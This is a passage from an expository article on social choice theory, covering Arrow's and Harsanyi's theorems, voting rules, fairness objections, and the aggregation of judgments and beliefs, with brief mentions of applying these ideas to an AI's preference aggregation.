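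Such a profile is easy to build under majority voting. Adding a fourth option, D, just below B in everyone's ranking gives Ines ABDC, Jonas BDCA and Kim CABD. A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. If the group starts with B, majorities will approve a swap to A, then to C, then to D. All three members prefer B to D, so the three votes leave everyone worse off.

Both theorems guarantee that every rule fails on at least one profile, but they don't establish how often such profiles occur. A group whose members mostly agree may never have one. Arrow stressed that he had shown only that every system can work badly at times.

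Groups can also make decisions without meeting Arrow's conditions. A committee can follow a fixed agenda, let the chair break cycles, or draw one member's ballot at random. Each method produces a choice, but the committee's choices need not follow from any single ranking. William Riker concluded that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an illusion. The economist James Buchanan had objected in 1954 that Arrow was transferring a property of individual choice to groups. His objection is compatible with a group having no coherent ranking, because he denied that a group needs one.

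Arrow also assumed that the group picks its rule before anyone knows the members' preferences. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted a group ranking for only one known profile. The irrelevant-alternatives condition doesn't restrict such a ranking, because it applies only to comparisons between profiles. Other economists proved similar impossibility results for a single profile in 1976, but they had to assume that the group ranks two pairs of options the same way whenever each member's preference over one pair matches that member's preference over the other.

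That assumption is hard to accept. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and the group must decide whether to move some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences about this transfer would be the same. The group would therefore have to approve the transfer in both cases or in neither, even though it takes from the rich in the first case and from the poor in the second.

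### Ruling out some profiles, or accepting a dictator

The five conditions conflict, so a group has to give up at least one. If it gives up the Pareto condition, it can meet the other four by ranking the options alphabetically, whatever its members want. Accepting a dictator also lets it meet the remaining four.

A more attractive choice is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every profile. Majority voting with an odd number of members meets the remaining conditions when preferences are single-peaked. It also meets them on a committee of three if at least two members have the same strict ranking in every allowed profile, and each member disagrees with both of the others in some profile. The majority ranking is then the one that the matching members share, and nobody is a dictator because each member is sometimes outvoted.

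Knowing something about the members is not always enough, though. Arrow pointed out that if people care only about their own consumption, a rule need not handle any other preferences. But suppose Ines, Jonas and Kim are dividing a pie with ten slices, and each wants as much of it as possible:

| Division | Ines | Jonas | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |

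Jonas and Kim prefer B to A, Ines and Kim prefer C to B, and Ines and Jonas prefer A to C. Assuming that people are selfish rules out many preferences, but not the ones that produce a cycle like this.

### The Borda count

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the irrelevant-alternatives condition. The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda count. With four options, each member gives four points to their favorite, three to the next, two to the third and one to the last. The group ranks the options by total points, so its ranking is always complete and transitive. The rule also respects unanimous preferences, because an option that everyone ranks above another gets more points from every member.

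Suppose Ines now ranks the options ABCD, while Jonas and Kim both rank them BACD. A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so the group prefers B to A. If Ines moves B from second place to last, A still has 10 points, but B drops to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The group then prefers A to B, although no member has changed their preference between the two.

Ines could exploit this by pretending to dislike B. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Iain McLean defends the irrelevant-alternatives condition by arguing that rules without it are very easy to manipulate in this way.

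Arrow defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. Gerry Mackie objected that the condition excludes much more than those preferences. In the 2000 US presidential election, Ralph Nader was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of the other two. The condition still forbids using their opinions of Nader to rank Gore against Bush.

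With the circular profile of ABC, BCA and CAB, the Borda count gives each option 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, so the group is indifferent between all three and has no cycle. The group avoids the cycle only if it scores all three options together and sticks to the result. If it recounts with only the two options on offer, A beats B by five points to four, as it would in a majority vote. B likewise beats C, C beats A, and the trader from the earlier example can collect the $90 again.

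Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's result mainly to a clash between two demands. Independence means that preferences about unavailable options don't affect the group's choice. Fixity means that the group chooses by the same preference relation whatever options are available. When an option becomes unavailable, a group that uses Borda scores can either keep the original scores, which violates independence, or recount, which violates fixity. Gibbard argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines any reason to want fixity. Choosing without fixity may be a good way to run an election, but it leaves the group with no single set of preferences that could be coherent.

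*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the Borda count and other voting rules depend on other options. It takes the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections, removes one candidate at a time, and checks whether the order of the others changes. One 2022 election had five candidates, which gives 30 comparisons, because each of the five removals leaves six pairs. The reported scores imply that 2 of the 30 changed under the Borda count. Six changed under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and 8 under the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates in rounds and passes on their votes.

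Of the five rules in the study, the Borda count most often scored best. But Sana and colleagues did not test rules that rank candidates by pairwise majorities. Without cycles or ties, removing a candidate does not change how such a rule orders the others, and cycles are rare in large elections.

The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker condition that the Borda count satisfies. It lets the group's ranking of A and B also depend on how many options each member places between them. That number roughly indicates how strongly a member prefers one to the other, but it also depends on which options are on the list.

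### Gaps, ties and oligarchies

The shrinking step in the proof relied on the group either preferring A to C or finding C at least as good. A group with incomplete preferences could instead leave A and C unranked. Then neither Ines nor Jonas gains sole power, and the shrinking can stop while the decisive set still has several members.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that if the group's preferences must be transitive but need not be complete, Arrow's other conditions (apart from the ban on dictators) lead to an oligarchy. The oligarchy may have only one member, who is then a dictator. When all the oligarchs prefer A to B, so does the group, regardless of what everyone else prefers. When two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences over A and B, the group leaves the pair unranked.

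Ignore ties, and suppose that some coalition could overrule an oligarch. The coalition's power would spread to every pair, so the coalition would be decisive. Now let all the oligarchs prefer A to B and everyone in the coalition prefer B to C. The group must then prefer A to C, even if the only members who do are the oligarchs in the coalition. Those oligarchs would therefore be decisive without the one who was overruled. This is impossible because the oligarchy is the smallest decisive set, so every oligarch has a veto.

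If the rule has to treat all members equally, everyone must be an oligarch. With a slightly stronger Pareto condition, only the strong Pareto rule is left. Under this rule, the group prefers A to B if at least one member does and no member prefers B to A.

Gibbard (2014) reached a similar result in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. He kept completeness but required only strict preferences to be transitive, so the group could be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, while preferring A to C. The outcome is again an oligarchy, but the group is indifferent when the oligarchs disagree. Gibbard wrote the paper in 1969–70 but did not publish it until 2014.

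Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare the two approaches using three members, all of them oligarchs, with the rankings ABC, BAC and ACB:

| Pair | Members' preferences | If the ranking may have gaps | If indifference may be intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Two prefer A, one prefers B | Unranked | Indifferent |
| B and C | Two prefer B, one prefers C | Unranked | Indifferent |
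| A and C | All prefer A | A preferred | A preferred |

A group that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, has no reason to refuse a swap of A for B and then of B for C. Those swaps would leave it with C, which every member ranks below A. A group that leaves both pairs unranked, and keeps what it has when in doubt, would refuse both swaps.

The two kinds of oligarchy are more similar than they sound. Suppose B came with a small bonus. An individual with a real tie between A and B would then choose B. Gibbard's group would still count as indifferent, because the members who prefer A would still object, so its indifference looks more like the unranked careers of the lawyer and clarinettist.

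Gibbard thought poorly of oligarchies of any size. A small one can ignore everyone else, and a large one will rarely agree on anything. If each member's preference between two options were decided by an independent coin toss, three oligarchs would agree a quarter of the time, but ten would agree only one time in 512.

Duddy and Piggins suggest softening the veto by letting group preferences come in degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which the group prefers A to B is, roughly, the share of members who do, so a single objector can keep it below 1 but can't push it down to 0. For the circular profile, the degrees are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 1/3 for A over C. These count as transitive under a lenient definition, which requires the degree for A over C to be at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

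A stricter definition requires the last degree to be at least as high as the lower of the other two, and this brings back the full veto. Even under the lenient definition, the group has to turn degrees into choices. If it acts on every degree above one-half, it is using majority voting again, which can produce cycles.

### Comparing one member's utility with another's

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, but adding up the members' utilities instead doesn't settle which option the group prefers, because we can choose the unit of each person's utilities freely. Suppose Ines gives A a utility of 4 and B a utility of 1, while Jonas and Kim each give A 1 and B 2. The totals are 6 for A and 5 for B. If we multiply Jonas's utilities by three, his preferences stay the same, but B now leads by 9 to 8.

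If we cannot compare the members' units, the group's ranking has to stay the same under every such change of scale. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility then returns, because the size of a utility difference means nothing when only two options are in view. For any member who prefers A to B, we can choose the zero point and the unit so that A gets 1 and B gets 0. Two profiles with the same individual rankings of A and B then have the same numbers, so the group must rank the pair the same way in both. We could learn more about the strength of a preference by bringing in a third option, but the irrelevant-alternatives condition forbids that.

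Setting everyone's scale by convention, with 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, violates the irrelevant-alternatives condition much as the Borda count does. A new option can become someone's best or worst, which changes their scale and can reverse the group's ranking of two existing options.

Grades offer a way to compare members without measuring how strongly they feel. Suppose each member rates the options from "terrible" to "excellent", and the group ranks them by their median grade:

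| Option | Ines | Jonas | Kim | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| C | Terrible | Poor | Good | Poor |

These grades fit the circular profile, but the group's ranking is BAC, with no cycle. It puts B above A even though Ines and Kim both prefer A. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that, with an odd number of members, ranking by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once those conditions refer to grades instead of rankings. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not allowed for this kind of voting. But this result depends on the members using the grades in the same way. If Kim's "acceptable" might mean the same as Jonas's "excellent", the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

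If the members' utilities can be compared, the group can use many more rules. It could rank options by total utility, as classical utilitarians do, or by the utility of whoever is worst off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Both rankings are complete and transitive, and neither makes any member a dictator.

Arrow's conditions apply only to the ranking of options, though, and a group that meets them can still be incoherent about gambles. Suppose option A gives Ines a utility of 1 and Jonas 0, while option B gives Ines 0 and Jonas 1. A group that ranks options by the utility of the worst-off member is indifferent between the two. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, so if the group applies its rule to expected utilities, it prefers the toss to either option. An expected-utility maximizer that is indifferent between A and B would be indifferent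 among A, B and the toss.

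## Adding up utilities works only under Harsanyi's conditions

A group that ranks lotteries by its members' total expected utility does not have this problem with coin tosses, because the total for a toss is the average of the totals for its two outcomes. Conversely, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) proves that if the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group goes along with its members whenever they agree, then the group must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

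### What Harsanyi assumed

The theorem concerns one group whose members have fixed preferences. The members and the group all rank the same lotteries and accept the same chances, since disagreement about the chances can break the result. There are three conditions:

- Every member's preferences over the lotteries are coherent.
- The group's preferences over the lotteries are coherent.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

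Take any utility functions U₁ to Uₙ that represent the members' preferences, and any function W that represents the group's. There are then weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The constant never affects a choice. The weights can be negative, because the third condition applies only when everyone is indifferent. A group that always wanted the opposite of what its members want would satisfy it. Stronger versions of the Pareto condition rule this out. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, matches each version to the signs of the weights:

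| Version | What the group must do | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent between p and q if every member is | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Find p at least as good as q if every member does | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Do the same, and strictly prefer p if at least one member does | All positive |

Arrow's version applies only when every member strictly prefers one option. It also gives weights of zero or more, as long as everyone strictly prefers some lottery g to some lottery h. Suppose every member finds p at least as good as q. If we mix a chance of g into p and the same chance of h into q, everyone strictly prefers the first mixture, so the group must too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the group finds p at least as good as q. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the same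 argument to derive Pareto indifference.

### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who are sharing out fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale can run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.8 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. To find the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two coin tosses:

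| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. If they care only about their own fruit, both are indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group's utility for two coconuts is 0, its utility for the apple and strawberry together must equal its utility for Ann's apple with Bob's coconut plus its utility for Bob's strawberry with Ann's coconut.

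Ann finds an apple as good as an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he doesn't mind which of these Ann has, so the group must also find them equally good. Let w be the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and let v be its utility when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut. Ann's apple contributes 0.8w and Bob's strawberry contributes 0.5v. The total is 0.8w + 0.5v, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

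This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. A committee often has to choose one option for everyone, so Ines can't have A while Kim has C.

The theorem still holds for such a committee. Each lottery gives the members a list of expected utilities. If two lotteries give the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too, and its utility can depend only on the list. Mixing two lotteries averages their lists and also averages the group's utilities for them. The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve averages.

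### The group's coherence is a premise

Both arguments rely on the group being an expected-utility maximizer. Harsanyi assumed this, so his theorem cannot show that a group of coherent members will be coherent. Majority voting among Ines, Jonas and Kim meets his first and third conditions, but the group still has circular preferences.

The forum post applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The post concludes that such an AI must add up people's utilities or risk making a choice that everyone likes less than an alternative. One commenter replied that most ways of combining preferences give up the group's coherence instead, which "is not inherently horrible."

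In the discussion below the forum post, its author gives a reason for members to want a group that adds. Suppose Ann and Bob have these utilities for three options:

| Option | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

A coin toss will decide whether the group chooses between A and B or between B and C. If the group looks after whoever is worst off, it will choose B in both cases, and Ann and Bob will each get 1. If it adds up their utilities, it will choose A in one case and C in the other, and each can expect 2. Before the toss, both would prefer that the group add. After the toss, one of them is about to get 0 and would prefer the other rule, so this argument for adding works only if that person can't back out.

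### The weights decide who wins

Harsanyi's theorem does not say which option a group should choose. Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kim have the following utilities, which fit their circular rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Kim | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total if Ines counts double | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Total if Kim counts double | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

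B wins if everyone's utilities have equal weight, A wins if Ines's count double, and C wins if Kim's count double. Each weighting gives the group a coherent ranking. With equal weights, a group that owns A might pay the trader a small fee to swap it for B, but it would then refuse every further swap.

All three sets of weights meet Harsanyi's conditions. "Equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the units of utility, because counting Kim double is the same as writing Kim's utilities on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

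The conditions rule out even less in this example than usual. If Ines, Jonas and Kim have weights of 30, 35 and 46, all three options get the same total, 53, and so does every lottery over them. No lottery can be better than another for all three members, because it would then have a higher total. The group therefore has no unanimous preference to respect, and any coherent preferences over A, B, C and their lotteries meet the conditions, including ones that rank the options alphabetically.

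The weights are also not unique here, because adding 30, 35 and 46 to any set of weights leaves the group's preferences unchanged. Pivato gives a condition that makes them unique, except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number. For each member, there must be two lotteries such that this member prefers one and everyone else is indifferent between them. Ann and Bob's fruit meets this condition because the group can change what one of them gets without affecting the other.

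Even when the weights are unique, they only describe preferences the group already has. Choosing weights for a new group requires something else, such as bargaining between the members or a convention that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 and count equally. The table's equal weights follow that convention.

Harsanyi recognized in 1955 that different observers could arrive at different weights. He later proposed choosing the units of utility so that all the weights are equal, but *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) points out that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this choice.

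The theorem also doesn't determine what should happen to the weights if Kim's preferences change. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 1991) explains that the theorem concerns a single profile of preferences. It therefore doesn't conflict with Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that have to work for every profile.

### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. They represent choices between lotteries, and a person's attitude to risk affects those choices. Weymark later developed the objection.

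Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but a group that adds up utilities would choose the equal outcome. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would make the same choice.

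A person with these utilities would also rather keep 5 units of well-being than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Under Harsanyi's conditions, a group's attitude to inequality matches its members' attitude to risk. The sum of utilities is a sum of well-being only if people are neutral about risks to their well-being, which is a further assumption and at first sight not very plausible.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would still have the group add up the same utilities, and was only refusing to call them welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi on this point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that before decision theory, saying one gain in well-being was twice as large as another probably had no precise meaning, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. In an analogy that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit to Greaves, people can agree that one box is bigger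 than another by seeing which fits through a door, without settling whether "twice the size" means twice the length or twice the volume.

But Greaves accepts a second objection, that even if each person's utilities measure their well-being, the theorem supports only a weighted sum, while utilitarians want everyone's well-being to count equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by assuming that we can compare people's levels of well-being and that an outcome is just as good if two people swap levels.

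Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They agree with Sen that Harsanyi's conditions don't guarantee that utilities measure well-being, but argue that utilities may still measure it and that stronger assumptions could guarantee that they do. The dispute doesn't affect whether a group is coherent, because the group maximizes the same sum whatever the utilities measure. It matters more for defending a particular set of weights as fair.

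### A fair group may want to toss a coin

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that the group is coherent. In a version of his 1967 example, a group has one prize and can give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. If winning is worth 1 to each and they have equal weights, the total expected utility is 1 either way, so the group is indifferent. Diamond thought the group should toss the coin, because this gives Bob "a fair shake."

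Suppose the group agrees with Diamond and thinks it equally good for Ann or Bob to have the prize. It then prefers the toss to either sure outcome, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. The group can still respect every unanimous preference, so the only one of Harsanyi's conditions it breaks is the requirement that the group itself be coherent.

Mongin and Pivato show that the group's preference for a coin toss violates an even weaker requirement than expected-utility maximization. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the prize, just as she would have without a toss. If it lands tails, Bob gets it, which the group finds equally good. The group therefore prefers the toss to giving Ann the prize even though the toss can't lead to a better outcome.

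Such a group also has to stop tossing the coin once someone has won. After Ann wins, the group can still either let her have the prize or toss again. If it considers only the remaining options, it will toss again and might pay a small fee each time. It can avoid this by treating the first toss as final, much as the job candidate in the dean's office could avoid a loss by sticking to a plan.

Harsanyi made two replies in 1975. The first was that groups should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen answered that the example calls those standards into question. Harsanyi's second reply was that a "great lottery of life" had already given Ann and Bob the same chance of being born into either position, so a second lottery adds no fairness. This reply assumes that a lottery over who someone will be should follow the same axioms as a lottery over what they will get. Simon Grant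 and colleagues rejected that assumption in 2010.

Another response is to count the procedure as part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is then a different outcome from being passed over without a toss, so a group can prefer the toss and still maximize expected utility. *Fairness and risk attitudes* notes that it remains unclear how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction.

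A group that cares about equality could instead keep its coherence and give up unanimity. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Utilities if heads | Utilities if tails | Each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann 9, Bob 81 | Ann 81, Bob 9 | 45 |
| Second gamble | Ann 25, Bob 64 | Ann 64, Bob 25 | 44.5 |

Suppose the group dislikes inequality and judges each outcome by adding the square roots of Ann's and Bob's utilities. The first gamble then scores 3 + 9 = 12 however the coin lands, and the second scores 5 + 8 = 13. The group maximizes its own expected utility by choosing the second gamble, although Ann and Bob both prefer the first.

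### Sharing a cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related objection to weighted sums. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake, and each person's utility equals the share they get. If Ann gets a share x, the group's utility is

W = w × x + v × (1 − x)

where w is Ann's weight and v is Bob's. If w is larger, the group gives Ann the whole cake, and if v is larger, it gives Bob the whole cake. If the weights are equal, the group doesn't care how it divides the cake, so the promise of one extra crumb would be enough to make it hand everything to either of them. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split.

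Ann and Bob are each indifferent between half the cake and a coin toss for all of it. If the group respects their indifference and prefers an even split to giving either person everything, it must also prefer the coin toss to giving either person everything, which is the preference Diamond defended. Ngo adds that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out.

The example depends heavily on utility being proportional to cake. If each person's utility were the square root of their share, an even split would give a total of about 1.4 with equal weights, compared with 1 for giving everything to one person, so the group would prefer to share. Weighted sums therefore work better for people who get less from each extra slice, or who dislike risk, than for agents that value every extra unit equally.

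All-or-nothing goals cause similar trouble. In an example from the forum post's comments, one agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. Both would rather toss a coin for control than fight, but each would rather fight than let the other win for sure. A group that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would has to rank the toss above both sure outcomes. The agents could toss a coin and build a coherent AI with the winner's goal. But one commenter objects that the compromise comes from the coin toss, and the AI does not have the preferences that the two agents hold jointly.

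### Relaxing the conditions

Harsanyi's conditions can partly fail. A group might be coherent except that it leaves some lotteries unranked. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) represents such a group, and each of its members, by a set of utility functions. The group or member finds one lottery at least as good as another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in its set.

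Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed that if such a group respects unanimity in the semistrong sense, each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of functions taken from the members' sets. Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if no member finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, the group doesn't either. As long as all the utility functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes, the group meets this condition exactly when every combination of the members' functions has a weighted sum in the group's set. At one extreme, a group that used every possible set of non-negative weights at once would rank two lotteries only when its members agreed.

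A group might also respect unanimity only approximately. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) lets the group prefer q to p, by at most ε on the group's utility scale, even when every member finds p at least as good. He proves that a group meets this condition exactly when some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights and a constant added, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. If this sum ranks one lottery above another by more than ε, the group must also prefer the first.

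Suppose there are three outcomes. One member likes the first best, the other likes it least, and both are indifferent between the second and third. The group's utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1. It breaches unanimity by 0.1, because it prefers the third outcome to the second when neither member does. Giving weight 0.9 to the member who dislikes the first outcome, whose utilities are 0, 1 and 1, and adding a constant of 0.05 produces 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Each of these is within 0.05 of the group's utility.

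The approximation is useful only if ε is small compared with the range of the group's utilities. If the group's utilities were 0, 0 and 1, the breach would be 1, the whole range. Even the best weighted sum would then be off by 0.5, and a constant of 0.5 that ignored both members would do just as well. Nascimento also keeps Harsanyi's assumption that the group maximizes expected utility. If a group's preferences are circular, it has no utility function for a weighted sum to approximate.

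## Disagreement about facts breaks the weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members and the group all assign the same probabilities to outcomes. In practice, members often want the same things but disagree about how to get them, so a group has to combine beliefs as well as utilities. Combining beliefs can go wrong even when utilities aren't involved.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent verdict

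Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kim are judges in a contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if a contract forbade some action and the defendant took that action, and not otherwise. The judges vote on each question separately:

| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did the defendant take it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas | No | Yes | No |
| Kim | Yes | No | No |
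| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers together contradict it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called it the discursive dilemma and pointed out that it can arise whenever a group votes on logically connected statements, even without a legal rule.

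It is closely related to Condorcet's problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If we change the three questions to "Is A better than B?", "Is B better than C?" and "Is A better than C?", the judges' answers give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

Two contradictory statements can't both win a majority, because the two majorities would share at least one member, who would have to accept both. But three majorities need not have a member in common, so three statements that conflict only when taken together can all win. Majority voting can therefore produce inconsistent verdicts exactly when the agenda includes a set of three or more statements that can't all be true, but could be if any one of them were dropped.

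In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered rules that treat all members equally and always give the same verdict on statements with the same pattern of support. If the agenda includes two independent statements and their conjunction, no such rule gives complete and consistent verdicts for every combination of consistent members. A later result of this kind implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

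The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on two of the questions and deducing the answer to the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a general version, in which a group settles statements in a fixed order and lets earlier decisions constrain later ones. But the result depends on the order:

| Questions the judges vote on | What follows |
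|---|---|
| The contract and the action | The defendant is liable |
| The contract and liability | The defendant did not take the action |
| The action and liability | The contract did not forbid the action |

Whoever chooses the questions determines the verdict, much as a committee chair can determine the winner by setting the order of votes. Requiring unanimity would also prevent a contradiction, but then these judges would not agree on an answer to any question.

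A better way to avoid the contradiction is to average the judges' probabilities. If each judge is certain of their answers, the group gives a probability of 2/3 to the contract forbidding the action, 2/3 to the defendant having taken it, and 1/3 to liability. These numbers are consistent because an average of probability functions is always a probability function. The contradiction returns only if the group then accepts every statement it considers more likely than not.

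### Combining beliefs and utilities together

A group could average its members' probabilities, add up their utilities and maximize expected utility. The group would then be coherent, but it could go against a preference that all its members share.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this defect is hard to avoid. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and that its values depend only on their values. They also assumed that the group adopts any beliefs its members all share, and that it never makes a choice when all of them would prefer another. The only way to combine beliefs under these conditions is to always copy the same member's beliefs.

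Mongin obtained a similar result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately. His theorem assumes that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, so each has one probability function and one utility function. The theorem covers a single profile, as Harsanyi's does.

A case with two members shows why combining them fails. Suppose Ann and Bob have different probabilities and sufficiently different utilities. Where they agree about the chances, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so the group's utility is w times Ann's plus v times Bob's. Its probabilities also have to be a mixture, with a share s of Ann's and 1 − s of Bob's. Multiplying this out splits the group's expected utility into four parts:

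| Part | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Ann's utility, using Ann's probabilities | w × s |
| Bob's utility, using Bob's probabilities | v × (1 − s) |
| Ann's utility, using Bob's probabilities | w × (1 − s) |
| Bob's utility, using Ann's probabilities | v × s |

Ann's preferences depend only on the top row, and Bob's only on the second. Some pairs of options differ only in one of the bottom two rows. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between such options, so the group must be too, which means the coefficients on both bottom rows must be zero. If w is zero, v can't be, so s is zero and the group has the same preferences as Bob. If w isn't zero, s must be 1, so v is zero and the group has the same preferences as Ann.

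For larger groups, Mongin's theorem requires a technical condition, roughly that nobody's probabilities (or nobody's utilities) can be calculated by combining the others'. Under the weaker versions of the Pareto condition, the group must use one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under the strong version, which also gives weight to a single member's preference when everyone else is indifferent, no solution exists unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Without the technical condition, other solutions sometimes exist.

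### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) use the example of a duel to argue that a group sometimes has good reason to ignore a unanimous preference. If they are right, these theorems are less troubling.

Suppose Felix and Oskar may fight a duel, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and each is 90% sure that he would win. Both therefore expect

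0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

from fighting, and both prefer it to calling the duel off.

If Felix and Oskar agreed on their chances of winning, they would never both want to fight. If p is the probability that Felix wins, he wants to fight only if p − 2(1 − p) is positive, so p must be above 2/3. Oskar wants to fight only if p is below 1/3. Their utilities add up to −1 whoever wins, so a group that gives them equal weight would call off the duel whatever it believed about their chances.

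Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in a 1997 paper. The published version, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some expect the bridge to sweep away their old way of life, and welcome this. Others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to make it a little more convenient. He argues that an international organization should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because their reasons conflict.

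*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which voters must decide whether to use a two-thirds rule to settle a proposed amendment. Some favor the amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. The rest oppose it and believe that more than two-thirds oppose it too. Everyone supports the two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it.

Such agreements are easy to construct. When Ann and Bob have different probability functions, Savage's axioms guarantee that there is an event Ann considers more likely than not and Bob considers less likely than not. If Ann prefers tea and Bob prefers coffee, they will both choose "tea if the event happens, coffee if it doesn't" over the reverse. Mongin shows that any two people who differ about probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways have infinitely many agreements like this.

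### A bet on the color of a cake

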